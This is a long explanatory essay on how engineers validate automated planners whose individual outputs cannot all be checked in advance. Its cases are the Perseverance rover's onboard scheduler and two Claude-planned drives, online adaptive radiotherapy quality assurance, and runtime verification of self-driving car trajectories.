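One set of test cases covered activities that depend on each other. Suppose D may run only when C has "finished". The test engineer leaves out the commands C needs, so C is never scheduled. D's condition then can't be met, so D isn't scheduled either. If the condition is instead "finished or not scheduled", D should run anyway. The engineers wrote down both outcomes beforehand and then checked that the software produced them. In driving, operators combine such conditions to keep one failed step from cancelling everything after it.

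Test engineers still had to judge the results by hand, searching warnings, event records and simulated telemetry for anything unexpected and presenting their findings at a review. When a new version of the flight software arrived, they reran a large part of the tests and looked for differences. Parjan and Gaines wanted to automate a smaller, representative set of these reruns to reduce the manual work, which had dominated the testing of Remote Agent's planner too.

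The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Programmers fixed some in the software, and the test engineer then repeated the scenario that had gone wrong. For others, the team introduced a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner depends on temperature readings, tables made on Earth and what happens while the rover is asleep.

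By the time of the main tests, Perseverance had spent more than a year on Mars under the old system. For more realistic inputs, the engineers took plans the rover had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days and converted them for the new planner. They also used plans from a month of fast driving to compare how far the rover would have driven under each system.

The Remote Agent team had no such history. Replayed plans probably resemble later inputs more closely than invented plans do. But operators had written the replayed plans for fixed times, and once they had a flexible planner they began to write different plans, with earlier drives and optional extras. Chien also describes the replays as secondary to the campaign's tests of individual functions.

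He also points out that the number of possible schedules grows quickly. A schedule changes with the temperature, the battery and the length of each activity, and every revision adds another point at which the day can go differently. The table of requirements shows that each one was tested, but not what share of the possible schedules the tests covered. The Deep Space 1 team had lacked the same measure of coverage.

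### What operators still check

Nobody reviews the schedules made on Mars, but operators check every file before they send it. Copilot, a scheduling program on Earth, first makes a schedule from the file. If Copilot cannot fit an activity in, another tool, Crosscheck, shows why. Ground software adds constraints that keep incompatible activities out of radio contacts and prevent mechanisms from running while they are too cold. It also looks for brittle activities, which a small delay would push out of their window. If an activity needs heating and has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the software adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and starts heating in time.

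The file then goes through SSim, a simulator based on modules of the real flight software. SSim starts from the latest data the rover has sent, validates the file, makes a schedule, and simulates the day, including revisions to the schedule. Operators also check the commands against the mission's flight rules. Around the time of landing, software covered only about 60 of roughly 800 rules, and people checked most of the rest by hand.

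Hazelrig and colleagues originally planned to simulate the "multiverse" of ways a day could go, and to change the plan wherever an outcome was bad. They now simulate only the most likely course of the day and deal with problems as they come up. In their view, the rover's normal use makes this safe enough. Most cameras work only in daylight, instruments on the same arm or mast cannot all work at once, and time windows and dependencies rule out many of the remaining combinations. If the simulation misses something, the flight software can still reject a conflicting activity, and the rover's fault protection can respond.

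Copilot uses the same underlying algorithms as the planner, and SSim contains parts of the planner's code, so neither is an independent checker. This overlap helps them predict the rover's behaviour. If a bug in the scheduler drops a drive, the simulation will probably drop it too, and an operator can notice that the drive is missing. A wrong assumption about temperature or energy is harder to spot because the simulated day may look normal. Connell and colleagues say that SSim relies entirely on predictions for temperature and also uses a predicted battery charge. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the mission was using three power models in 2025 and had not reconciled them.

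Checking every schedule in this way would be impossible. Preparing a plan for one Martian day takes a shift averaging just under six hours, and the rover revises its schedule about 16 times a day. Sixteen such shifts would take around 96 hours, not counting radio delay.

The mission kept the old system ready as a fallback. Before the handover, the team wrote down what would make them return to it, such as planning shifts that remained too long or a simulator problem that left commands unchecked. They were especially wary of heating, and expected to switch back if it behaved oddly in any way.

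### The record since October 2023

By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 uplinked plans over 656 Martian days. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles, about 28 per plan, and the rover had driven 17.4 km under its control. Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), a later talk with the same title, reports over 400 plans, over 700 Martian days and over 20 km by December 2025. The mission has gone back to the old system for software updates, safe mode and the weeks when the Sun blocks radio contact with Mars, but never because of a fault in the planner.

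If only a forced return to the old system counts as a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/10,688, or about one in 3,600 schedules. That bound is too low, because the 28 or so schedules from one file share the same activities and often the same weather, so they are not independent trials. Counting by file gives 3/384, or about one in 130. Even this bound is uncertain, because the team gave the planner more freedom during the period. It also applies to the planner and the operators' checks together, and nobody knows how the planner would have done without those checks.

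There were smaller failures. By early 2025 the mission had filed 159 incident reports, 25 of them connected with the new way of working. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes one and a half of the six to the planner's software, three and a half to heating and one to a procedure on the ground, counting a half where other causes contributed. In one case, operators activated a plan by an unusual radio route, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the file. Far more of the reports concerned problems caught on Earth than problems on the rover.

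Some of the planner's effects were unwelcome but not faults. To avoid overcharging the battery, the planner keeps the computer awake, which drains more energy than shedding the excess would. Requirements tests can easily miss such effects because the software does exactly what it was asked to do.

The mission still considers the trade-off worthwhile. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report a significant fall in idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in science productivity. Most of this evidence comes from people who built or run the planner, but the mission's continued use of it is also some evidence of its value.

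### Two routes written by Claude

The On Board Planner decides when the rover drives, but not where. Radio signals take about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Human planners instead study the terrain and mark out a route as a series of waypoints, usually at most 100 metres apart. The rover takes up a new set of instructions at each waypoint.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives for which Claude did this work. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, on the rim of Jezero Crater. Claude used slope data and high-resolution pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then produced a continuous path.

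*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the procedure in more detail. JPL engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, the format human planners also use for their commands.

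Human route planners can't be tested at increasing levels of fidelity either, and the mission already had ways to check their routes one at a time. Because Claude's routes used the same format, engineers could check them the same way. Neither JPL nor Anthropic describes an earlier campaign in which Claude planned many sample routes and people counted the bad ones.

### The digital twin and the sand ripples

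Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic, which describes the twin as a simulation in daily use, says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. These checks are distinct because commands that are compatible with the flight software can still lead the rover into sand.

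The figure of 500,000 counts the quantities that the engineers looked at in the simulation, presumably including positions and temperatures, not the number of drives they simulated. A very detailed simulation of one drive will find a command that the flight software would refuse. It won't show what happens if the ground is softer than the model assumes, unless someone reruns it with softer ground.

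Engineers made the one correction that Anthropic describes. They had ground-level images, which Claude had not received, that showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic calls this and the other changes minor. JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners seems to conflict with this account, unless JPL meant only the orbital images and slope data.

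If Anthropic's account is right, the review worked because the reviewers had evidence that the planner lacked. A second program that judged the route from the same orbital pictures might well have approved the corridor unchanged. This is a reason to give a checker its own source of information, even when the planner seems reliable.

On Mars, the rover's AutoNav system was a further safeguard. As the rover drives, AutoNav analyses pictures from its cameras and steers around obstacles between the waypoints. IFLScience reports that the rover performs dozens of safety checks several times a second. AutoNav therefore acts as a runtime monitor, although it also plans the rover's path over short distances. According to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet*, the rover departed slightly from its planned route because of what it found on the way. JPL has published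 a map of the second drive showing the planned and actual routes.

AutoNav had earned trust over years of driving, and Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, writes that the rover now covers almost all its routes without direct human intervention. But AutoNav has only the rover's own view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead. A good long route can therefore keep the rover out of dead ends, while AutoNav can make up for small errors in that route.

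None of these safeguards is certain to detect soft ground. In 2009 the rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). People had planned Spirit's drives, so the danger is not specific to AI. Pictures and slope data show the shape and surface of the ground, but they may not show whether it will support a wheel. If the planner, the digital twin and the hazard avoidance all rely on the ground's appearance, they can all be wrong about the same patch of sand, which would be a common-cause error.

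### How far the comparison goes

Two drives seem to be Claude's whole record on Mars so far. In August 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still cited the 2025 test as the example of AI-planned driving, and Loupia described AI route preparation as a tool NASA was testing. In their announcements, JPL and Anthropic gave few technical details and did not say how many routes Claude proposed, how many the engineers rejected, or how often the digital twin revealed a problem.

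After two successes, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, on the failure rate. This bound applies to the routes after engineers had corrected them, with AutoNav driving. The mission safely used a route written by a language model twice, but these drives don't show that it could have skipped the review.

Ranking the planners by their records would also be a mistake, because their tasks differ. The On Board Planner arranges activities chosen by people, within limits people have set, and its typical failure is a dropped observation. Claude had to interpret images and choose a path over unfamiliar ground, where the worst failure is the loss of the rover. Nobody has given the two planners the same task, or tried the same planner both with and without a review of each plan.

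The time available explains more of the difference in testing. Engineers could spend hours checking Claude's route because the rover was parked until the route was ready. The On Board Planner has to respond when a drive ends early, and the rover may be out of contact with Earth at that point, so JPL had to test the planner beforehand.

With Claude, each drive needs a new plan and a new check. JPL's engineers estimate that using the model would halve route-planning time. That helps only if reviewing a route stays much quicker than drawing one, and a reviewer who has to study every ripple in the pictures may end up redoing much of the planner's work.

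Both JPL and Anthropic hope that such models will one day work on board rovers and distant probes. Engineers on Earth, who noticed the sand ripples, would then no longer review each route, so people would need grounds to trust the planner in advance, as they did with the On Board Planner. But that scheduler was a small program whose steps people had written, so JPL could prove that it always finishes, replace a troublesome calculation with a table and leave out features that would take too much work to test. None of these methods applies directly to a language model.

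## Radiotherapy plans made while the patient is on the table

Some radiotherapy machines make a new plan at every visit, from a scan taken minutes earlier. A patient on the treatment table can't wait hours for the plan to be checked, as a parked rover can. Hospitals were unusual in already testing individual plans on the real machine before treating anyone with them, but the new machines left no time for that test.

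### Making a plan and testing it on a phantom

A radiotherapy machine aims X-rays at a tumour from many directions, so that the tumour receives a high dose and the tissue around it much less. Thin metal leaves slide in and out of the beam to shape it. Planning starts with a CT scan, on which doctors outline the target and the nearby organs they want to spare. They then set dose goals for each. The prostate goals in *Validation of a patient-specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* (Nasrallah, Zeverino and colleagues, 2025) include that at least 95% of the target should receive 95% of the prescribed dose, and that at most 20% of the rectum should receive 70 gray (the unit of absorbed dose). An optimiser searches for leaf positions and amounts of radiation that meet the goals, and the planning software predicts the resulting dose throughout the body.

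The result is a long list of machine movements that nobody has carried out before. The software may model narrow gaps between the leaves badly, the plan may require movements that the machine cannot make accurately, or part of the file may be lost in transfer to the machine. Checking an individual patient's plan is called patient-specific quality assurance. Physicists usually do this by delivering the plan to a phantom, a test object with detectors that takes the patient's place.

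*Clinical Workflow of Spine Stereotactic Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery* (2026) describes how one clinic does this. The clinic's phantom is a polystyrene cylinder containing 977 small radiation detectors. The planning software recalculates the dose as if the cylinder were lying on the table, the machine delivers the plan, and the physicists compare the two dose patterns. Nearly all plans pass at the first attempt. The others are typically intricate plans for large targets, and the physicists re-optimise them to reduce the beam output required.

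This is a hardware test of a single plan, the level of testing that was too slow for the van's route in the opening example. Hospitals had time for it because they use each plan many times. The prostate patients in Nasrallah's study were prescribed 39 sessions, so one phantom test could cover 39 treatments. The test has high fidelity for the machine but low fidelity for the patient, because the phantom is a plastic cylinder with no lungs, bones or bladder.

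US professional bodies strongly recommend the check. *Assessment of using a gamma index analysis for patient-specific quality assurance*, a paper on Japanese practice, warns that hospitals that skip the check may become overconfident in their machines' precision, and mentions a tragedy reported by the New York Times.

### The gamma criterion

Comparing measured and calculated doses point by point would fail many good plans. The dose falls steeply at the edge of a target, so a detector one millimetre out of place can give a very different reading even if the machine has done nothing wrong. The gamma criterion therefore tolerates a small error in dose, a small error in position, or a bit of both. With a criterion of 3%/2 mm, the software takes a measured point, looks at the calculated doses around it, and finds the smallest value of

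γ = √((distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 3%)²).

The point passes if γ is no greater than 1.

Suppose percentages refer to a dose of 2 gray, and a detector measures 1.90 gray where the calculated dose is 2.00. The difference is 5%, so γ for that location is 5/3, or 1.67. One millimetre away, the calculated dose is 1.94 gray, which differs from the measurement by 2%. For that location γ is √(0.25 + 0.44), or 0.83, so the measured point passes.

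Task Group 218 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set out common limits in its report. According to *Comprehensive validation of halcyon 2.0 plans* (Laugeman, Heermann and colleagues, 2020), physicists should use a 3%/2 mm criterion and ignore points that receive less than 10% of the dose. At least 95% of the remaining points should pass, and physicists should act if fewer than 90% do.

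A pass rate is a crude summary of a plan because it doesn't show where the failing points are. If 1,000 points count, 50 can fail without breaching the 95% limit, whether they are scattered or all next to the spinal cord. Pass rates also depend on the equipment. *Implementing log file-based patient-specific QA for VMAT plans* (2026) derived limits for four checking systems from their usual results. At 2%/2 mm, the pass rate below which action would be needed was about 79% for one system and 91% for another.

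### A new plan for each session

A bladder fills, gas moves through the bowel and tumours shrink, so the anatomy in the planning scan is soon out of date. The traditional remedy is a margin around the target, which exposes healthy tissue to a high dose. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team makes a new plan for the day's anatomy while the patient stays on the table, and may be able to use a smaller margin. Most of the evidence below concerns Ethos, a system made by Varian. A typical session has six steps:

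1. The machine takes a cone-beam CT scan of the patient on the table.
2. Software outlines the target and organs on that scan, and clinicians correct the outlines.
3. Software deforms the original planning scan to fit the day's anatomy. The result, a synthetic CT, combines the day's shapes with tissue densities from the planning scan.
4. Ethos recalculates the dose of the original plan on the synthetic CT (the "scheduled" plan) and optimises a new one (the "adapted" plan).
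5. A separate program, Mobius3D, recalculates the dose of the adapted plan.
6. Clinicians choose one of the two plans, and the machine delivers it.

The physicists set the optimiser's goals beforehand but cannot adjust the details during the session. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical experience on patient-specific quality assurance for CBCT-based online adaptive treatment plan*, compared adapted plans with the originals in 98 cases. Modulation, a measure of how intricately a plan varies the beam, differed by at least 10% in 45 of them. A phantom test of the original plan therefore can't count as a test of the adapted one.

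The scheduled plan is a convenient fallback because its leaf movements have usually been tested on a phantom. It may fit the day's anatomy badly, but clinicians can see how badly in step 4, before they choose a plan.

### What hospitals do instead

Hospitals cannot test a plan on a phantom while the patient is on the table, so they combine several other checks, each of which misses certain kinds of error.

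| Check | When | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning and end-to-end tests | Before the first patient, then at intervals | Faults anywhere between scan and delivered dose | Faults peculiar to a later plan or patient |
| Independent dose calculation | Before each adapted plan is used | Errors in the planner's dose calculation | Wrong scans or outlines, and errors common to both programs |
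| Clinician review | Before each adapted plan is used | Bad outlines, poor coverage of the target | Errors in data that the screen does not display |
| Delivery logs | After each session | Leaves or beam output that departed from the plan | Errors that were already in the plan |
| Sampled measurement | After treatment, for some plans | Errors in the dose calculation, changes over time | Errors in plans outside the sample |

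One way to validate a planner is an end-to-end test, in which testers put a phantom through the whole session as if it were a patient. In *Development of a phantom-based end-to-end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues, 2026), the phantom had a 3D-printed pelvis in a slot. The physicists digitally moved the prostate 10 mm towards the head in the phantom's planning scan, so that Ethos would find different anatomy on the table and have to adapt. Once Ethos had made the new plan, they replaced the pelvis with a detector, delivered the plan and compared the doses.

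They repeated this six times with good agreement and then introduced errors. The test clearly detected a 3 mm shift of the phantom, a 3% change in beam output and the wrong scanner setting. It did not detect a 1° error in the beam angle or a 1% change in output. These two errors changed the dose to the target by at most 1.2% but the dose measure for nearby organs by up to 5.6%. *Dosimetric Validation of Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Janiszewska and Raczkowski, 2026) reports another end-to-end test, in which plans were adapted between two phantom anatomies and the differences in the target were at most 1.0%.

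Some machines also measure the beam during treatment. Nasrallah and colleagues work with tomotherapy, in which 64 leaves open and close as the beam circles the patient. A detector behind the patient can show how long each leaf was open, and comparing those times with the plan after each session reveals delivery errors without a phantom. They acknowledge that this cannot verify an adapted plan beforehand, but the machine has an interlock, a runtime monitor that stops the beam if a leaf's opening time is wrong by more than 70 milliseconds.

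Another safeguard is to limit how far an adapted plan may depart from the tested one. A hospital in Herlev, Denmark, which began using Ethos in 2019, aims to keep the beam output per gray below a fixed ceiling and within a set amount above the original plan's value. These limits keep the planner closer to the range in which the physicists have evidence of how it performs.

Guidance has moved towards this combination. Task Group 219 of the AAPM recommended in 2021 that physicists do a second calculation for every plan of this complexity. According to Niedling and colleagues, a 2024 white paper by Indrin Chetty and colleagues for the American Society for Radiation Oncology accepts that measuring every adapted plan is not always feasible, but calls for end-to-end tests from scan to delivery, ideally with independent measurements. *Characterization of Plan Complexity and Its Role in Quality Assurance*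 (2026) describes a hospital where physicists measure the original plan on a phantom and rely on Mobius3D for the adapted ones. For the study, they also measured five adapted plans per patient to find out whether the original plan's result predicted theirs.

### What 80 clean measurements support

Zhao, Stanley and colleagues (2022) report the best-known sampled measurements in *Do we need patient-specific QA for adaptively generated plans?* They took one scheduled plan and five randomly chosen adapted plans for each of 16 patients who had already had adaptive treatment on Ethos, and delivered all 96 plans to a block of water-like plastic. The block had an ion chamber in the middle, a small detector that measures dose very accurately at one point.

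All 96 readings were within 3% of the predicted dose, though the largest deviation was 2.9%. The adapted plans had skipped the phantom but did no worse than the scheduled ones, with an average deviation of 1.3% compared with 1.7%. The physicists also delivered 48 of the plans to a cylinder lined with detectors. All passed at 3%/2 mm, with a lowest pass rate of 97.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that hospitals may not need to measure every adapted plan. They recommend measuring a sample every couple of months and checking for changes after any major software upgrade.

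For the question of whether hospitals can do without the phantom, only the 80 adapted plans count. The calculation behind the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

This assumes that the 80 plans are independent. The five plans for each patient share the same goals, beam directions and disease, so they may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 16 independent results and the bound would be 17%. The detector cylinder received 32 adapted plans, for which the bound is 8.9% even if they are independent.

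Shen and colleagues had a larger sample of 98 cases. They measured the first adapted plan in each case on the day of the treatment, and all passed. The bound is 3.0%. Independence is easier to defend here because each case contributed one plan.

A bound of 3% or 4% is less alarming here than it would be if each failure could kill a patient. A failed reading in the ion-chamber study would have meant a dose more than 3% off at one place in a plastic block. Most patients also have many sessions, which dilutes an isolated error but not one that recurs at every session. A dose that is 7% too high in one session out of 39 raises the total by about 0.2%, or by 1.4% if there are only five sessions.

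Neither the ion-chamber study nor the study of 98 cases included an adapted plan that failed measurement, so neither can show whether Mobius3D would have caught one. In the ion-chamber study, Mobius3D passed all 48 plans it checked, at a lenient 5%/3 mm, but all 48 were good plans. In the study of 98 cases, it flagged a few adapted plans (the paper gives both two and four), all of which then passed measurement. *Is it still necessary to perform measured based pre-treatment patient-specific QA* (2023) has the same limitation, since Mobius3D and two detector systems approved all 30 plans.

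Later sampling detects some errors much better than others. If a software upgrade makes every plan deliver a dose 5% too high, the first few measurements will probably reveal it. But if 1% of plans are bad and a hospital measures ten a month, the chance of finding at least one bad plan in a given month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and any patient whose bad plan is found has already been treated.

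### The dispute over measurement

Physicists had argued about phantom checks for years before online adaptation. Zhao and colleagues cite research that ranks the phantom check among the least useful common quality controls for detecting errors. They add that when a plan fails, most clinics measure it again or switch to a less sensitive method, which casts doubt on the value of the first measurement. Nasrallah and colleagues cite many studies in which the gamma criterion missed clinically relevant errors. Qubala, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-specific quality assurance at the Heidelberg Ion Beam Therapy Center*, review ten years of measuring every patient's plan. The measurements took a lot of work, and the reasons for the occasional deviations remained unclear.

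A measurement, however, uses the real beam, so it can reveal errors that a second calculation misses. Zhao and colleagues give the example of planning software configured for large fields, which may model small openings between the leaves badly. An intricate plan can then pass a second calculation but show a large discrepancy when measured. A program that checks only the plan also cannot detect faults in the machine.

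*Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 207 conventional plans, 14 of which failed on the phantom, whereas the adaptive studies had no failed plans. The physicists recalculated all 207 with a different company's program, which simulates the paths of individual particles. To catch all 14 failures, they had to set the required pass rate at 97%, and at that level the program also flagged 28% of the plans that had passed on the phantom.

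They had chosen the 97% to fit those 14 plans, so they tried it on new plans for a month. One of 110 plans failed on the phantom. The calculation flagged it, along with 32 plans that passed. The failed plan, a complicated treatment of both breasts, passed after the physicists halved the maximum speed of the leaves. Because only one plan failed, the trial gives very little evidence about how often the calculation would miss a bad plan.

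False alarms cause little trouble with conventional plans because physicists can measure the flagged plans. Xu and colleagues calculate that measuring only those would have saved about 385 minutes of machine time in the month. Physicists can't measure a flagged plan on the phantom while the patient is on the table. If almost a third of adapted plans raised an alarm, clinicians would often have to use the scheduled plan or postpone the session, and they might come to ignore the alarms. Loosening the limit avoids this but lets more bad plans through.

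*Evaluation of Calculation-Based Patient Specific QA for Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*, a white paper by Sibolt, Booth and colleagues, offers a little evidence on whether Mobius3D would catch a bad adapted plan. The paper, whose authors received payment from Varian, covers the first 45 adapted plans at Herlev, which were among the earliest adaptive treatments. One plan failed when physicists measured it after treatment. Mobius3D also failed that plan at 2%/2 mm, and at 3%/2 mm gave it a lower pass rate than the others. Some adapted plans therefore do fail measurement, although Herlev's measurements used a stricter form of the gamma criterion than the ion-chamber study did.

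The panel also deliberately introduced errors. In one test, physicists increased a plan's beam output by 25%, and Mobius3D still gave it a pass rate of 97.8% at 3%/3 mm. The results warrant some caution because they don't worsen steadily as the error grows (10% too little radiation scored better than 5% too little), but they are a good reason not to rely on a pass rate alone. Mobius3D also displays the average dose to the target, and in another of the panel's tests, a 2% increase in output raised that average by about 2%.

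In another test, on a bladder plan, Mobius3D detected a 1° error in beam angle better than the phantom did. The physicists had written that error into the plan file, where the program could read it. If the file is correct but the machine itself is 1° off, a calculation made beforehand cannot detect the error.

Xu and colleagues interpret the reports of Task Groups 218 and 219 as saying that calculation should supplement measurement, not replace it. Online adaptive treatment can't follow that advice before delivery. The closest substitute, proposed by both Zhao's group and the Varian panel, is to calculate every plan and regularly measure a random sample. The panel suggests measuring the sample monthly or quarterly.

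### The same company and the same scan

Shen and colleagues found Mobius3D adequate for their adapted plans, but warn that the results might be biased because Varian makes both Mobius3D and Ethos. They recommend an independent calculation before hospitals give up measurement completely. Several of the same physicists later worked on *art2dose* (2024), a platform developed at their university for checking the dose in online adaptive plans.

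Programs from the same company may use different methods and still depend on the same beam data or the same mistaken assumption. Hospitals can do little about this, because both of Varian's beam models arrive fixed except for one setting, which concerns the gap between the leaves. Sibolt and colleagues identified 32 ways the checking process could fail and scored each for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. But they explicitly left out common-cause errors in the two beam models, which they expect hospitals to deal with during commissioning, so their analysis can't settle whether the checker is independent enough.

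Changing the supplier would not be enough, as one experiment shows. In *Quality assurance of online adaptive radiotherapy workflows using film dosimetry*, Hoffmans, Nelissen and colleagues (2026) put radiation-sensitive film inside a 3D-printed copy of a woman's upper body and ran adaptive sessions on Ethos. In three sessions they deliberately started from the planning scan of a different patient, whose body had a similar diameter but very different internal anatomy. Ethos deformed that scan to fit the printed body, and the densities in the resulting synthetic CT were wrong by up to 1,000 Hounsfield units, roughly the difference between air and water.

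The film showed dose errors of up to 7% of the prescription. In one of the two film layers, the pass rates for the three sessions were 94%, 92% and 86%, even with a lenient 4%/2 mm criterion. Mobius3D passed every plan because it had calculated its doses on the same faulty synthetic CT. Any other company's program would have made the same mistake with the same input. Clinicians might also have missed the errors, since Ethos calculates the dose on the synthetic CT but displays it on the day's scan, which looks normal.

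The usual phantom check would not have caught this error, because physicists recalculate the plan on the phantom's own simple geometry and so do not test the synthetic CT. Zhao and colleagues say their measurements have this limitation. Restoring the phantom check before every session would close some gaps but not this one. The film revealed the error only because it was inside a body-shaped phantom that had gone through the whole session.

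No hospital would knowingly use another patient's scan, and Hoffmans and colleagues, who had a grant from Varian, judge the clinical workflow to be safe. The synthetic CT was accurate in most of their other tests. But an unsuitable planning scan would affect every session, so the error would not average out. Hoffmans and colleagues suggest calculating the dose directly on the day's scan, and the newer version of Ethos in Niedling's test optimises its plans that way. This removes the deformation step, but if the second calculation also uses the day's scan, both calculations will share any error in that scan.

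### A wrongly drawn target

Suppose the software outlines a prostate one centimetre too low and the clinician doesn't notice. The optimiser then targets the wrong place. Mobius3D would confirm that the dose will go there, a phantom measurement would match the predicted dose, and the delivery log would show no errors. These checks miss the mistake because they compare the plan with its delivery or with another calculation, not the outline with the patient.

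Conventional treatment has the same gap, but doctors draw the outline once and have at least a day before treatment to reconsider it. In online adaptation, staff have to approve new outlines at every session while the patient waits. The Varian panel concedes that this urgency can make human error more likely. *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (2024) identifies specific cognitive biases in staff decisions during adaptive sessions, and recommends training staff to overcome them and changing the technology and the organisation.

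End-to-end tests could in principle cover the outlining software too. But in Niedling's test the software did not work reliably on the phantom, which was mostly uniform plastic with a small piece of anatomy in the middle, so the physicists drew the outlines by hand. The test therefore did not cover the part of Ethos that interprets images. That part needs validation on scans of real patients, and Srinivasan and Njeh (2026), in *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence*, call for hospitals to do this locally and to keep monitoring the results. Some countries are still developing common standards. In Australia and New Zealand, Shepherd, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to the Future*, pointed out that best-practice guidelines were still needed.

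## Automated cars that check each trajectory before driving it

A radiotherapy team has minutes to check a new plan, but an automated car has only milliseconds. The car's planner produces a trajectory, which specifies the car's position and speed over the next few seconds, and replaces it after the car has driven only a fraction of it. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* mentions planners that do this 20 times a second or more, so a check that took longer than 50 milliseconds would fall behind.

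Test driving alone can't establish that the planner is safe. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 440 million kilometres of testing to show, with 95% confidence, that it performs better than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years, and would have to start again after each major software change. Pek and colleagues also estimate that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, even if each variable, such as position or speed, can take only 20 values. Many of these situations would be nearly identical, but nobody knows in advance which ones would expose a fault.

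They therefore propose verifying each trajectory while the car is driving. Engineers then need to trust a small checker and a fallback, but not the planner.

### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

This idea comes from control engineering. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a system that switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is meant to combine the features of the first subsystem with the safety of the second. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide set based on Sha's slides, includes a diagram with a safety check and switching logic between the two subsystems and the output.

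Sorting a list is a simple example. One sorting program is fast but may contain bugs, and another is slow but short enough to prove correct. The fast program sorts the list, and a checker then checks whether the items are in order and none has been lost or added. If the result fails the check or arrives too late, the slow program sorts the original list, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

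A moving car can lose its fallback, unlike a list, where the original is always still available. Braking that would have prevented a crash a second ago may now be too late. The checker must therefore make sure the fallback will still work after the car drives the next part of the trajectory. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

### Verifying a trajectory and a way out of it

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The software calculates the space that the vehicle might occupy at each moment and the space that other road users might occupy. If the two never overlap, the trajectory is safe under the uncertainties and behaviours included in the model.

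The space that other road users might occupy grows quickly with time. Ignoring speed limits, a car that may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch after one second and a 20-metre stretch after two. So a checker that required the whole of a long trajectory to be safe would reject many reasonable ones.

Pek and Althoff's solution is to verify only the first part of the trajectory, together with an emergency manoeuvre that can follow it. They call this manoeuvre a fail-safe trajectory. Each cycle works as follows:

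1. The software predicts every position that other road users could legally reach. In the version by Pek and colleagues, vehicles may not reverse in their lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane for oncoming traffic.
2. It finds the last point on the planner's trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those positions.
3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a safe state, such as standstill in a suitable place.
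4. If the first part of the planner's trajectory and the fail-safe trajectory both avoid the predicted positions, the car may drive the first part. It keeps the fail-safe trajectory in memory.
5. If any step fails, the car continues with the last verified combination, including its fail-safe trajectory.

The proof of safety is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle, it either receives a newly verified combination or keeps the old one, which already allowed for everything others could legally do in the meantime. The car therefore always has a safe trajectory to follow.

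This works only if the state at the end of the manoeuvre is safe indefinitely, because otherwise a crash could follow just after the period the software checked. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) gives an example of two overtaking trajectories that were both collision-free for their full 3.5 seconds. One ended at 10.3 m/s with enough room to stop behind the next vehicle. The other ended 2.7 metres further on at 11.1 m/s, and a collision was then inevitable.

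### A worked example

Suppose an automated car follows another car at a distance of 20 metres, and both are driving at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The planner's trajectory continues at the same speed, because the car in front will most likely do so too. The checker has to allow for an emergency stop. In Pek and Althoff's driving tests, the automated car could brake at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and other vehicles could brake at 5 m/s². With these values:

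Automated car's stopping distance = 12 × 0.3 + 12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 21.6 m

Front car's stopping distance = 12² ÷ (2 × 5) = 14.4 m

Smallest safe gap = 21.6 − 14.4 = 7.2 m

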